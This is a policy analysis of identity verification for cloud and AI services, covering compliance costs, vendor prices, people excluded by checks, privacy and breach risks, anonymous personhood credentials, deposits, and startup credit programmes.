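A check that prevents abuse may still cost too much to run or to pass. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated what its 2024 proposal would cost providers, assuming that an operations manager would spend about 20 minutes collecting and verifying each new customer's details. At $118 an hour, the average wage doubled to cover benefits and overheads, this comes to $39 per account. BIS expected each provider to open between 100 and 1,000 covered accounts a year, so the checks would cost a provider roughly $3,900 to $39,000 a year.

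BIS's estimate of the number of accounts looks far too low. At the lower end, it assumes that 20 firms open 100 accounts each, or 2,000 a year in the whole US industry. At their fastest, the PurpleUrchin miners could have opened that many at GitHub in half a day. BIS also says that four large providers dominate the market, but it doesn't assume that they open more accounts than other firms. It counts only new accounts, although the rule would also cover existing ones.

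BIS estimates the total cost to industry at $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The upper figure is more than 600 times the lower one, mostly because BIS didn't know how many firms resell cloud services. It included all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers in the upper estimate, though it said most of them probably wouldn't be affected.

### What a small provider pays before it checks anyone

A small provider has to write a customer identification program (CIP) and keep it up to date however few customers it has. These are BIS's lower estimates for a provider with 100 new accounts a year and no foreign resellers:

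| Task | One-off cost | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $1,806 | |
| Writing the CIP | $9,440 | |
| Updating the CIP | | $4,872 |
| Certifying compliance to the department | | $1,729 |
| Checking 100 new customers | | $3,894 |

The yearly costs total about $10,500, or $105 per new account, and the checks themselves make up just over a third of that.

Some of these small providers may be individual developers. Suppose a freelancer in Ohio rents a large server and resells parts of it to ten local firms, which run their own software and pay her $20 a month each. The rule covers US resellers, so on BIS's figures she would take in $2,400 a year and spend about $6,600 on updates and certification before she checked anyone. BIS would let her adopt another provider's CIP, which should reduce that cost a lot, but BIS's estimates assume that every firm writes its own.

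BIS considered exempting small firms but decided against it because attackers could use even a small provider to reach the wider network. This is a reasonable concern, since criminals would soon learn which providers didn't have to check them. Voci, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, predicts that the costs would be prohibitive for new and small providers. If BIS insists on a CIP, he asks it to set lighter duties for these providers based on their size, products and risk.

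The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, thinks BIS has left out most of the cost. One of its members estimates that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a CIP. That is over 100 times BIS's estimate of $9,440, which covers 80 hours of a manager's time and no engineering. The coalition is right that many sign-up systems can't handle identity documents and selfies, and that someone would have to connect those systems to a verification service and store the records securely.

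But the coalition doesn't break the $1 million down, and the draft rule doesn't require documents and selfies from everyone. A small provider can also buy much of what it needs. The payments company Stripe offers a ready-made verification page and stores the documents itself, so they never reach the provider's systems (*The easiest way to verify identities*). Persona, a verification company, gives eligible startups and small businesses 500 free checks a month for a year. These services wouldn't write the CIP or track a customer's foreign owners. A small host that mainly serves individuals would probably spend well over $9,440 in its first year, but far less than $1 million.

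### Why bank reviews are a poor comparison

The coalition also says that banks spend $500 to $4,500 on each know-your-customer (KYC) review, which would make BIS's $39 figure far too low. The coalition's figures come from a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software to banks. According to the same survey, a review takes 31 to 210 days. Nearly all the banks had 500 to 3,000 full-time staff managing KYC, and most did 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month.

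Even a bank with the smallest team and the most reviews would therefore complete only eight per employee each month. Banks can't be spending that long on ordinary personal accounts, which many people open on a phone in an afternoon. The survey must mainly cover complicated business customers, whose owners and sources of money a bank has to investigate. A cloud provider might have to do similar work when a company with owners in several countries rents a large cluster, but not when a student rents a $5 server.

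The coalition has a better case on the number of accounts. It points out that there are nearly 200 million live websites, and that a hosting company might have to check a customer every time someone starts a new one. We can't work out from this how many accounts the rule would cover, because one customer can own many websites and most of the 200 million aren't new. But it suggests that 1,000 a year is far too low for a large host.

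### What automated checks cost

An automated check of a document and a selfie costs much less than $39. Didit's *Verified API Access for AI Model Providers* lists a price of $0.33, including a liveness test and an analysis of the customer's internet address. Stripe charges $1.50. Sumsub's *Pricing & Plans* lists $1.35 per check with a minimum bill of $149 a month, and Persona's *Plans Overview* lists $250 a month for 500 checks and $1.50 for each additional check.

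The monthly minimums hardly matter to a large provider, but they can make checks expensive for a small one:

| Vendor | Cost per check at 10 a month | Cost per check at 1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Didit | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Stripe | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Sumsub | $14.90 | $1.35 |
| Persona | $25.00 | $1.00 |

The table leaves out free introductory checks and assumes that Persona counts a document and selfie as one check.

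Other vendors charge similar amounts. Trust Swiftly's *Identity Verification Pricing Comparison (2026 Update)* collected list prices from about 30 companies in October 2026, and most of those that publish a price per check charge less than $2. iDenfy, which Hetzner uses, charges $1.35. Trust Swiftly sells checks too, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can look up the prices. Trust Swiftly says prices are rising, partly because AI helps fraudsters produce better fakes. It also says a company with more than a million checks could build its own system and run it for less than a cent per check, after a high upfront cost.

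### A provider with a million sign-ups

Suppose a provider gets a million sign-ups a year and checks every one. A customer might rent a basic server for $5 a month or take a $300 trial. The table compares the cost of each kind of check with these two amounts.

| Cost per check | Basis | Total per year | Time for a $5 server to bring in as much | Share of a $300 trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | Didit's list price | $330,000 | 2 days | 0.1% |
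| $1.50 | Stripe's list price | $1.5 million | 9 days | 0.5% |
| $39 | BIS's estimate for a manual check | $39 million | Nearly 8 months | 13% |
| $500 | Cheapest bank review | $500 million | More than 8 years | 167% |

If checks cost the provider $500 per customer, it couldn't offer small accounts. At $39, it might keep the trial, but it would struggle to make money on the $5 server and would need about 165 full-time staff to do the checks. At $0.33 or $1.50, it could operate much as before.

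Every sign-up counts as a customer in these figures, but most people who try a free service never pay for it. If 5% of sign-ups become paying customers, the provider spends $6.60 per paying customer on automated checks at Didit's price, or $780 on manual checks.

The cost of automated checks also includes handling the cases that software can't settle. If 3% of the million applicants needed a person to look at their documents, at BIS's figure of $39 each, the provider would spend $1.17 million on those 30,000 cases. That is more than three times Didit's bill for the whole million. Many providers would be tempted to save that money by rejecting these applicants without looking at their documents, which would hurt the honest people among them.

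A provider's costs also depend on whether it pays for failed checks. Didit and Sumsub charge only for successful ones, but Stripe charges for every completed check, whether or not the person passes. The PurpleUrchin miners tried to open 20,725 GitHub accounts in a month. If a bot network did the same at a provider using Stripe and completed a check for each account, the provider would owe about $31,000 at list price, even if every check failed.

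### People who can't pass

Some honest people can't pass a document check. Many people, especially in poorer countries, have no official identity document, and others have one that the software doesn't recognise. Stripe accepts documents from over 100 countries, which leaves out many others. Stripe's developer guide, *Before going live*, warns that the company may not be able to verify everyone, such as people with unsupported documents or those who refuse to let software analyse their faces, and recommends that businesses provide another way to verify them.

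OpenAI requires identity checks for some of its AI models, and ordinary people can fail them. Its *API Organization Verification* asks for an original, physical government document with a photograph, and sometimes a selfie. The company rejects expired documents, scans, student cards and digital identity cards. A 16-year-old learning to program may have only a school card, because she is too young to drive in many countries and has never needed a passport. Someone whose government has replaced plastic cards with an app would have the same problem. A person can also fail because the photograph is blurred or no longer looks like them. Stripe says that poor images are the most common reason for rejecting legitimate users, so a cheap phone camera may be enough to keep someone out.

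Requiring a payment card excludes people too. In most countries, a student with a national identity card but no bank account can't start Google Cloud's trial, because Google asks for a card or other payment method. A provider that accepted an identity document instead of a card would give that student access, but one that required both would exclude everyone who lacked either.

Much less is known about people who could pass a check but give up. Based on hundreds of thousands of checks, Trust Swiftly says that paying only for successful ones saves "only a few percent in volume". This suggests that only a few in a hundred people who start a check fail or abandon it. But the figure excludes people who leave as soon as they see the request. Many of those who stay probably need to get into a bank account or something else they value, and someone comparing free trials may be more likely to leave.

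The provider's losses also depend on who leaves. If 5% of the million sign-ups go on to rent a $5-a-month server for a year, they bring in $3 million. If the check puts off a tenth of these customers, the provider loses $300,000, about as much as it pays Didit. If it puts off only people who would never have paid, the provider loses no revenue and may save money on free computing. Those people might include most of the students and hobbyists, so a provider could sensibly decide that a check was worthwhile even though it kept out the people free tiers are supposed to help.

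### OpenAI's organisation verification

The best-documented reaction from developers is to a check introduced by OpenAI, whose customers query its models and don't rent machines from it. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organisations would have to verify themselves with a government-issued ID from a supported country before they could use some of its most advanced models. Singh reported for Business Standard that each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days and that some organisations wouldn't qualify. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* reports that OpenAI blamed a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its rules.

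Developers complained on OpenAI's forum almost immediately. In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, one objected to giving biometric data to an outside company that might go bankrupt or be hacked, and to the 90-day limit, which is a problem for anyone who runs several organisations. When OpenAI extended the requirement to GPT-5, *The broken OpenAI Persona Identity Verification* expressed hope that companies would move to OpenAI's competitors.

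Many of the later complaints came from people who had agreed to the check but couldn't get through it. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a developer had used their ID to verify a personal account, then failed to verify the business account that mattered more to them. They couldn't try again, and someone replied that they would probably have to wait 90 days or use an ID that hadn't already verified an organisation. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI* describes a case in which the user passed the document check, but OpenAI still refused access and wouldn't explain why.

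The problems lasted for months. On 12 November 2025, OpenAI_Support (2025) said in *"Verify Organization" Issue* that the company was looking into the failures. Two days later, vb (2025) wrote on the forum that OpenAI had deployed "another fix". One thread about failed verification, with 43 replies and more than 8,500 views, was still active in April 2026.

These threads show that the failures were real, but not how common they were. People who verified in two minutes had no reason to post, and one frustrated developer may have accounted for twenty of a thread's views. OpenAI hasn't published how many organisations tried to verify or what share of them failed, and nobody has counted how many left.

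OpenAI could have avoided some of the anger over its ID checks. It still says that nobody can manually override a result or give further details about a decision, so a person who fails because of a technical fault may have no way to get the result corrected. The limit on IDs now looks even stricter, since one person can verify only one account or organisation and the current rules don't mention a 90-day period. The limit makes it harder for fraudsters to reuse an ID, but if a cloud provider copied it, freelancers who manage accounts for several clients would have trouble.

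However, people who fail OpenAI's check keep the access they already had. A reply in *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible* points out that only particular models and features needed verification, so a hobbyist could keep using the others without showing a document. The 2024 cloud proposal would be harsher for foreign customers, who would normally have to pass a check before opening even a free account.

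### Are small developers put off?

There is good evidence that some developers dislike identity checks and that some honest ones fail them, but hardly any on whether checks lead developers to give up projects, start fewer companies or move to another provider. The coalition and Voci predict that customers would leave US providers for foreign ones, but neither has measured it. Voci's reason is that foreign providers generally don't verify identity. However, two foreign providers, Hetzner and Flow Swiss, check documents for at least some customers, so a German hobbyist who left AWS to avoid showing a passport might have to show it to Hetzner instead.

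Didit sells identity checks and would seem to profit if every provider checked everyone, yet it tells AI companies not to check developers at sign-up. It says a check at that point puts off the most people and protects the least, and it expects plenty of honest developers to refuse to show a document for a hobby project. This is a seller's judgement, because Didit gives no drop-out figures and is also trying to win over customers who worry about losing users. In Didit's illustration, 85% of accounts get no identity check and only 3% get a full check of a person or company. For a million accounts, that would cost about $22,000, compared with $330,000 for checking them all.

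For someone with a valid passport and a decent phone, an identity check is about as much trouble as setting up a new payment card. *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* says that OpenAI's check takes a few minutes, and Didit claims that its own usually takes less than one. People who respond to complaints about friction usually cite such short times, but these don't account for developers whose checks fail, who may lose several days or never get in.

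Checks might also help small developers by keeping free offers open. Heroku ended its free plans partly because of fraud, and every student who used them lost more than the few minutes a check would have taken. Flow Swiss introduced its document check so that it could keep its free trial. If each abuser uses up a whole $300 trial, a check that costs $1.50 pays for itself by stopping one abuser in every 200 sign-ups. If each abuser instead keeps a free build account worth $15 a month for one month, the check has to stop one in every ten. These figures value the computing at list price, which is higher than the provider's own cost, so the check would have to stop somewhat more abuse to save the provider money.

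Large providers would presumably check documents already if doing so always saved them money, since no law stops them. AWS has instead dropped the card requirement for most new customers. It has better data than anyone outside the company, and apparently expects to gain more from easy sign-up than it loses to abuse. But AWS has less reason to consider phishing victims whom a check might have protected, or students in countries whose documents the software can't read.

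## What would checks cost in privacy, and can that cost be lowered?

After a developer passes an identity check, someone else may hold pictures of her passport and face for years. If thieves copy them, she can't change her face or date of birth as she would a password. Her risk depends on who receives the pictures, how long they keep them and whom they may share them with. The three largest cloud providers don't ordinarily ask trial customers for documents, so Anthropic's published terms are a more useful example. However, those terms apply to people who query Claude, not to people who rent machines.

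### What happens to a document at Anthropic

According to its help page *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic asks for a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes a live selfie. Persona, the verification company, collects and holds the pictures. Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems, but it can open the records through Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic is the "data controller", so it decides how Persona may use the data and how long it is kept.

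The check collects more than pictures. The privacy policy that Anthropic brought in on 8 July 2026 also lists the ID number and date of birth on the document, the result of the check, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements that let software recognise a face. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the policy.

Anthropic doesn't say on the help page how long it keeps any of this data. In one version, it says Persona must delete the data in line with Anthropic's retention limits and the law. Another version, probably later because it also covers businesses, omits that sentence and refers to "fraud prevention partners" in places where the first names only Persona. The contract may still require deletion, but a user can't tell from either version whether her passport will be kept for a week or five years. By contrast, the 2024 US proposal would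 explicitly require cloud providers to keep customer records for at least two years after an account closes.

It is also unclear who could obtain the document. The help page limits sharing outside Anthropic and its partners to cases where the law requires it. The privacy policy, which covers personal data in general, is broader. According to ConductAtlas's record of the policy, Anthropic may give data to the authorities or others if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, deal with fraud or enforce its own terms. A user could argue that the narrower promise takes priority because it is specifically about verification data, but she would be relying on a help page rather than the policy itself.

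Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that the July changes apply only to consumer accounts. Developers who use the company's developer platform have separate commercial terms.

Criminals can also pose as the authorities to obtain customer data. The Paypers' *IDScan admits to 150 mln people data breach* (2026) reports that Revolut, a financial company, admitted disclosing sensitive client information after receiving fraudulent requests from what looked like a real government agency's email domain. A provider that holds a million passports has to expect such requests, and a small provider may have nobody trained to recognise them.

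### What else a document reveals

A provider that only wants to stop repeat sign-ups doesn't need to know a user's nationality, but a passport shows it. In October 2026, several Russian citizens said they had lost access to Claude after verifying with Russian passports. One was a paying subscriber living in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers the service, and others were in Georgia and Armenia, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026).

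Nobody has shown that nationality caused the bans, and Anthropic's published rules don't exclude Russian citizens. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* describes another user who seems to have been in Russia, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, and that may explain the ban. Anthropic also tends to ask for documents when it already suspects an account. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes a spokesperson saying the check applies to a "small number of cases" involving signs of fraud or abuse. Some of these users might therefore have lost their accounts whatever passport they had shown. But the subscriber in New Zealand couldn't find out whether his nationality was the reason, and he wouldn't have had to wonder if the check hadn't revealed it.

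### What a breach exposes

IDScan, a company in Louisiana, checks identity documents for car rental firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries. In September 2026, a criminal marketplace was selling access to more than 153 million scans of US and Canadian driving licences, along with 10 million ID cards, 3 million travel documents and 579,000 medical cards. Help Net Security's *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web* (2026) reports that the journalist Brian Krebs confirmed the leak by finding his own record and those of people who let him look for theirs, then traced the data to IDScan.

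IDScan has acknowledged that an intruder may have copied names and ID numbers, but it hasn't said how many people were affected (Smalley, 2026, *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*). The 153 million figure therefore comes from the hackers selling the scans. It is plausible, because IDScan claims in its own materials to have records of more than 150 million licences, according to The Paypers. The company also told search engines not to list its notice about the breach. Someone who had once shown a licence to rent a car could easily have missed the notice, and may never have heard of IDScan.

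A smaller breach in 2025 at Discord, a chat platform, shows why appeals are a privacy risk. Hackers broke into a customer-service contractor that reviewed identity documents from users appealing decisions about their age. Discord says the hackers may have seen the ID photos of about 70,000 users. The hackers dispute that number, and Greig's *Discord says 70,000 users had government IDs exposed in third-party breach* reports a claim that they took more than 2 million images. They also obtained names, email addresses, internet addresses, support messages and some billing details, so a thief could link a person's ID to their activity on the platform.

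Discord insisted that this was a breach of the contractor, 5CA, and "not a breach of Discord", according to Fortune (2026). The distinction helps decide which company to blame, but it makes little difference to users who handed over their licences to keep using Discord.

Honest people who fail an automated check need someone to review their case, and the reviewer needs to see their identity document. A provider could still delete the document after the first check, ask the customer to send it again if she appeals, and delete it again after the decision. This would inconvenience the few who appeal, but the provider wouldn't have to keep every customer's passport in case of an appeal.

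How much a thief can take at once depends heavily on how long the provider keeps documents. Suppose a provider checks a million people a year at a steady rate, and the average account lasts a year.

| When the provider deletes the document | Documents in storage at any time |
|---|---|
| Two years after the account closes | 3 million |
| Seven days after the check | About 19,000 |
| One hour after the check | About 114 |

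Seven days is a realistic storage period. Fortune reports that Discord allowed storage for up to seven days when it tested Persona's age checks on a small number of users.

Short retention offers much less protection against an intruder who stays. The Paypers cites reports that attackers were inside IDScan's systems for a year. They could have copied each document as it arrived, in which case a seven-day limit would have protected almost none of the million. It is safer for the provider never to receive the picture. Arlazarov (2026), in *Data breaches make the case for minimizing identity data in KYC*, argues for designing checks so that outside companies receive and store as little sensitive data as possible.

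### The case for anonymous computing

For some people, a leaked name is worse than a leaked passport number. A dissident might rent a small server to host a website that criticises her government, or to get around its censorship. If the cloud provider has her name, the government might obtain it through a legal request, a fraudulent one or a breach. She may decide the risk is too great, even if the provider is in another country and would resist legal requests.

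The US proposal could also affect tools that people use to protect their privacy. It covers proxy services, so the Internet Infrastructure Coalition thinks BIS might also apply it to virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt customers' internet traffic and hide it from outsiders. The coalition points out that VPN customers can't install their own software on the provider's machines, so VPNs shouldn't meet BIS's definition. It also warns that some people would give up VPNs if they had to identify themselves. Its claim that the proposal would in effect make everyone get a licence to use the internet is an exaggeration, unless BIS read its own definition as broadly as possible.

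Security researchers want anonymity for a different reason. Someone studying a criminal group's software may rent a disposable server so that the group can't trace her to her employer or home. She doesn't necessarily need to hide from the provider, so an identity check harms her only if her record leaks. A hobbyist who runs a discussion site about an embarrassing illness is in much the same position. Such hobbyists probably far outnumber dissidents, though most of them have less to lose.

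Phishers also benefit when a provider doesn't know who its customers are, and the provider can't offer anonymity only to people with good reasons for wanting it.

One reply to these concerns is that most customers have already given up their anonymity. Someone who pays by card has normally identified herself to her bank, so an investigator can trace her name through the provider's billing records and her bank. A provider that already has her real name and billing address would learn little more from a passport.

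Customers who pay by card already give up some privacy, but paying by card still keeps some information separate. The bank knows who a customer is but not what she runs on the server, and the provider may know little about her beyond the details on the card. The bank can also send her a new card if thieves copy the number. A document check puts her verified identity and her activity in the same place. Most new AWS customers now haven't given a card, so requiring a document from them would be a much bigger change than requiring one from Google's trial customers, who already supply a payment method.

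### Cato's argument against broad KYC

The Cato Institute, which opposes broad KYC rules for AI, argues that such a rule makes sense only if some transactions are unusually risky, other remedies are inadequate, and companies can recognise the risky transactions. Companies must also not misuse the data they collect, and finding illegal activity must lead to useful enforcement. Cato doubts that most of these conditions hold for AI.

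In its main example, an AI lab has to ask a business customer how many accounts it wants, what share of them will do cybersecurity work and what that work involves. Routine work such as installing security updates might count as cybersecurity work, so a lab that feared penalties would report every borderline case. Criminals would lie about their plans, so the lab would get truthful answers only from honest firms.

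Cato's evidence comes from banking. Reporting rules for US banks cost $59 billion in one year and produced 28 million reports but led to only 275 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) investigations. That is about 100,000 reports and $215 million per investigation. These figures understate the benefits, because other agencies also use the reports and the rules may deter some crime. Still, they suggest that collecting more records won't help much unless someone has time to read them.

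Cato also worries that a lab's records would show which firms were testing which systems and where the weaknesses were, so anyone who stole them would have a list of targets. Cloud providers checking identity wouldn't normally ask what a customer plans to do, so this objection is weaker here. But the 2024 proposal would also have providers log the internet address and time of each access. With a name attached, those logs could show roughly where a person was and when.

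Cato predicts that researchers and journalists might avoid a monitored service or switch to foreign or open-weight models. This is plausible, but Cato doesn't measure it. It wants governments to test heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and better security practices before turning to KYC. Heavier penalties seem unlikely to do much about foreign attackers, since Cato itself says that US subpoenas have little force in some countries. Better security would help against both foreign and domestic attackers.

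Cato accepts KYC for a small group of customers who get early access to a lab's most capable systems. It objects to collecting data from many people to find a few, which is what checking every free cloud account would do.

### What does the provider need to know?

A provider can stop one person from opening a thousand free accounts without knowing anyone's name, as long as it can tell that each person has only a few. If Heroku had been able to enforce a limit of one account per person, the PurpleUrchin miners would have needed 100,723 people to open their accounts there.

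Proof of personhood is a way to enforce such a limit. It is evidence that an account belongs to one real person, given without revealing who that person is. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital credential that would provide it. An issuer would give each person at most one, and services couldn't use it to track people, even if they shared data with one another or with the issuer. It could work like this:

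1. An issuer, such as a government office or a bank, checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential.
2. The applicant's phone creates a long random number, called the secret. The issuer signs it digitally without seeing it, using a technique called a blind signature.
3. When she signs up for a cloud trial, the phone sends the provider a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that she holds a secret signed by a recognised issuer, and it doesn't reveal the secret or her name.
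4. The phone also calculates a code from the secret and the name of the service, and the proof shows that it did so correctly.
5. The provider looks for the code in its records. If the code is new, the provider opens the account and stores the code. If not, it knows that this person has signed up before.

The calculation in the fourth step is

code = H(secret, service name)

where H is a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The same secret always produces the same code at AWS, so a new email address or phone number doesn't help a repeat customer. At Google it produces a completely different code, and the two companies can't tell that the codes belong to the same person. A provider could also allow three accounts per code, which would help freelancers who keep their clients' work separate.

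This protection would prevent AWS, Google and Microsoft from finding a customer who had split a job between them. They could agree to use one shared service name, such as "cloud trials", which would give her the same code at all three. They could then limit her to one trial across the industry, but they could also match her accounts. Governments would have to decide before they wrote the rules whether keeping her accounts unlinked mattered more than catching split jobs and repeat trials, because the same code can't do both.

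### What exists so far

Parts of this are already in use. When Anthropic suspects that a Claude user is under 18, the user can verify their age through Yoti, a separate company. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says Yoti deletes the selfie and document as soon as the check is done, and sends Anthropic only a pass or fail. People who have Yoti's app can instead share only that they are over 18. In another of Anthropic's checks, Persona keeps the document. Deletion is easier for an age check, though, because it doesn't require recognising the same person next month.

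The EU is introducing a digital identity wallet, an app that can hold official documents and share selected facts from them. A 2024 regulation requires member states to offer one by the end of 2026, and lets people use pseudonyms with services that have no legal need to identify them. Pseudonyms would protect a developer's privacy, but she could still sign up repeatedly if she could create as many as she liked. To detect repeat sign-ups, a cloud provider would also need a code that stayed the same each time she signed up.

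A scheme that gives people free computing, like a free trial, has to stop anyone from collecting twice. UNICEF's digital inclusion team, the Connect and Compute Foundation and the company Self Labs plan to help governments in emerging markets give citizens, schools, clinics and small businesses an allowance of AI computing. According to Biometric Update's *Self brings identity verification to universal basic compute initiative*, a person scans a government-issued credential, and Self confirms that they are real and eligible without sharing their data with UNICEF or anyone else. Each person gets one allowance, however many accounts they have.

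This scheme is close to what a cloud provider with a free tier would need, but most of the description comes from Self and its chief executive. Biometric Update doesn't report how many people have received an allowance or how many tried to claim a second one, so there is better evidence that someone wants to build such a scheme than that the scheme works.

Some digital IDs can share only the facts a service asks for, whereas a photograph of a plastic licence shows everything printed on it. But Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse digital IDs, including mobile driving licences, for their identity checks.

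### What proof of personhood can't do

If a customer with an anonymous credential sends phishing emails, the provider can ban her code. The ban may be quite effective, because a new email address won't get her back in. But the provider can't give investigators her name, which is what BIS wanted. The credential's designers could let a court order reveal the holder's name, but someone would then have to keep a list connecting people to credentials, and a dissident might no longer trust the credential.

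The credential's reliability also depends on its issuers. If one corrupt issuer creates 100,000 credentials for people who don't exist, a fraudster can open 100,000 accounts at every service that accepts them. If providers accept only a few trusted issuers, they exclude people who lack the right documents or whom those issuers refuse. A dissident, for example, may be unable or unwilling to ask her government for a credential.

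Privacy also depends on how a scheme creates its codes. If they come from a random secret, replacing a lost phone's credential with a new secret changes the codes, so a banned customer could claim to have lost his phone to evade the ban. A scheme can avoid this by calculating the code from information in the passport instead. But the government that issued the passport has that information, so it might be able to calculate the code too and identify the holder's account. Someone with two passports might also get two codes.

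People can sell or lend their credentials, as they do with bank accounts. A fraudster might pay a stranger $20 to open an account, far more than the 26 cents a seller charges for a phone check with a US number, and he can use each stranger only once per service. But a phisher or a large company could afford that, as with a document check. Lending would also be less risky for the stranger than it is with a document check, because the police wouldn't find her name on the account.

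### Deposits, prepayment and deletion

Providers could also limit disposable accounts with money, or check a document and then throw it away.

| Method | What the provider learns | Effect on someone opening many accounts | Can it help to name a culprit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document check, with the document kept | Name, face and everything on the document | Needs a new identity for each account | Yes, if the document is real and the customer's own |
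| Document check, then deletion, with a code kept | The same, but briefly | Needs a new identity for each account | Not once the name is gone |
| Personhood credential | That one person holds the account | Needs a new person for each account | No |
| Refundable deposit | Payment details | Loses money on each account the provider closes | Sometimes, through the payment |
| Prepayment | Payment details | Pays for all the computing | Sometimes, through the payment |

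A refundable deposit costs an honest customer very little. If a provider holds $20 for three months, she loses about 25 cents in interest at 5% a year. A fraudster loses much more, because the provider keeps his deposit when it catches him. In the earlier example, he made an average of $14 per account when the provider closed 70% of them before they earned anything. Losing a $20 deposit on each closed account would reduce his average profit to zero. If the provider later caught the other 30% and kept those deposits too, he would lose an average of $6 per account, slightly more than if an identity check raised the cost of an account to $20.

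A deposit works only if the fraudster pays with his own money. If he uses a stolen card, the card's owner pays the deposit. Some students can't spare $20 for three months. A provider that closes an account by mistake would also be taking an innocent customer's money, and the provider would have a reason not to look hard for such mistakes unless someone else decided the appeals.

Prepayment would end mining and the resale of trial credit more reliably. If the PurpleUrchin miners had had to pay for computing in advance, they would have lost $99.87 of every $100 they spent. Poison Claude would lose at least $85 of every $100 at the prices it charges. A provider could accept prepaid vouchers bought with cash and never learn a customer's name. But requiring prepayment for everything would eliminate the free tier, and it wouldn't stop phishers, who would willingly pay $5 in advance for a server.

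A provider that deletes identity documents after checking them still has to keep something to recognise a returning customer. It could put the document number through a one-way function and store only the result, but a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, and a thief with an ordinary gaming GPU could try them all in seconds. To prevent that, the provider would have to mix in a secret key and store the key somewhere else. It could also keep the customer's name but delete the pictures, which would preserve some of the record's value to investigators while leaving less for a thief to steal.

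Providers could let each applicant choose among these methods. A student without a bank account could show a document, and a dissident with money could prepay. But a fraudster would choose the cheapest method. If the provider also accepted a 26-cent phone check for the same free account, hardly any fraudsters would pay the $20 deposit.

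## Do startup credit programmes need stricter checks than free trials?

Fraudsters can choose which offer to target as well as which checks to face, and startup credit programmes give away far more than free trials do. AWS Activate now offers up to $200,000 in credits (AWS, 2026), which is double the figure used earlier and a thousand times the most that a new customer can get from AWS's ordinary trial. An award of that size would nearly pay for a training run of 10²³ FLOP.

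Most startups get much less, but even the average is large. AWS says it has given more than $8 billion in credit since 2013 and that over 350,000 startups have joined its programme. That averages about $23,000 per startup, or more than 100 times the credit in an AWS free trial.

A startup also loses less from a check than a hobbyist does. A hobbyist who wants to try a small machine tonight may give up if the provider asks for a passport. Founders applying to AWS Activate already fill in a form about their company and usually wait 7 to 10 business days for an answer, so an extra check that takes a few minutes will rarely deter them.

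### What the programmes offer and ask for

| Programme | Without an investor or accelerator | With one | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Activate | $1,000, rising to $5,000 for some | Up to $200,000, and more for some AI firms | Website, business email, funding details, a code from the referring organisation |
| Google for Startups Cloud | Up to $2,000 | $25,000 through some accelerators; up to $200,000 with venture capital, or $350,000 for AI firms | Email that matches the website, proof of investment |
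| Microsoft for Startups | $1,000, then $5,000, then up to $150,000 with heavier use | Often $100,000 from the start | LinkedIn profile, company registration, record of use, an investor's code for the faster route |

A founder applying to AWS for startup credits describes her product, its customers and her latest funding round, and uses an email address at the company's domain. AWS's *Apply for Activate Credits* also requires a paid account and a company website or profile, but AWS doesn't list a registration certificate or a founder's passport among its requirements. To get more than $5,000, she needs a code from an "Activate Provider", such as an accelerator or a venture capital firm, and the amount depends on the provider. For these larger awards, AWS largely relies on the provider to know the company.

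The organisation doesn't have to be an investor. SVB's *AWS Activate Credits* offers $5,000 to the bank's new and existing customers, including companies that have raised no outside money. The chip maker Nvidia can also refer members of its startup programme, Inception, according to *NVIDIA Inception × AWS Activate*, a member's complaint on Nvidia's forum. A founder on AWS's help forum, re:Post, reports receiving $5,000 and then $25,000 this way, but says AWS refused the company $100,000 several times, even though the company had spent $20,000 on Nvidia GPUs. These are individual reports, but they suggest that AWS doesn't give its largest awards to everyone Nvidia refers.

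Google wants proof of investment for its larger awards. Google Cloud's *Questions?* asks for links to public sources about the company's funding, or confirmation from the investor if the company is still secret. The headline amounts also exaggerate what a startup gets for free. According to Google Cloud's *Extend your runway with support that grows with you*, credit covers the whole bill in the first year, up to $100,000, or $250,000 for an AI company, but only 20% in the second year. A fraudster would have little interest in the second-year credit, because a startup would have to pay $400,000 of a $500,000 bill to receive the last $100,000.

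Microsoft releases credit in stages. It gives the first $1,000 to a founder who verifies her identity, for example through LinkedIn, and raises the limit to $5,000 once it confirms that the company is a registered legal entity. To reach $25,000, the startup must use at least five Azure services over about 60 days. The $50,000 stage requires seven services, and the $150,000 stage requires ten and about $3,000 of usage a month. *Microsoft for Startups*, a page by InnMind, which lists deals for founders, says Microsoft had cut the first stage to $200 by October 2026, which would make it no larger than an ordinary Azure trial.

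AWS and Google don't say in their programme descriptions whether the credit includes GPUs. Microsoft offers GPUs to eligible startups and lists them among the extra benefits for companies with a code from one of its partner investors. These benefits can include short-term access to connected H100s. Microsoft allows reservations of up to 60 days, charges them against the startup's credit, and may withdraw quota that the startup hasn't begun using within 48 hours.

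Having credit doesn't guarantee access to a GPU, though. In Microsoft's *1,314 questions with Azure*, a list of forum posts, one founder asked for more time because his credits were about to expire and approval of his GPU quota had been delayed.

### How much misuse is there?

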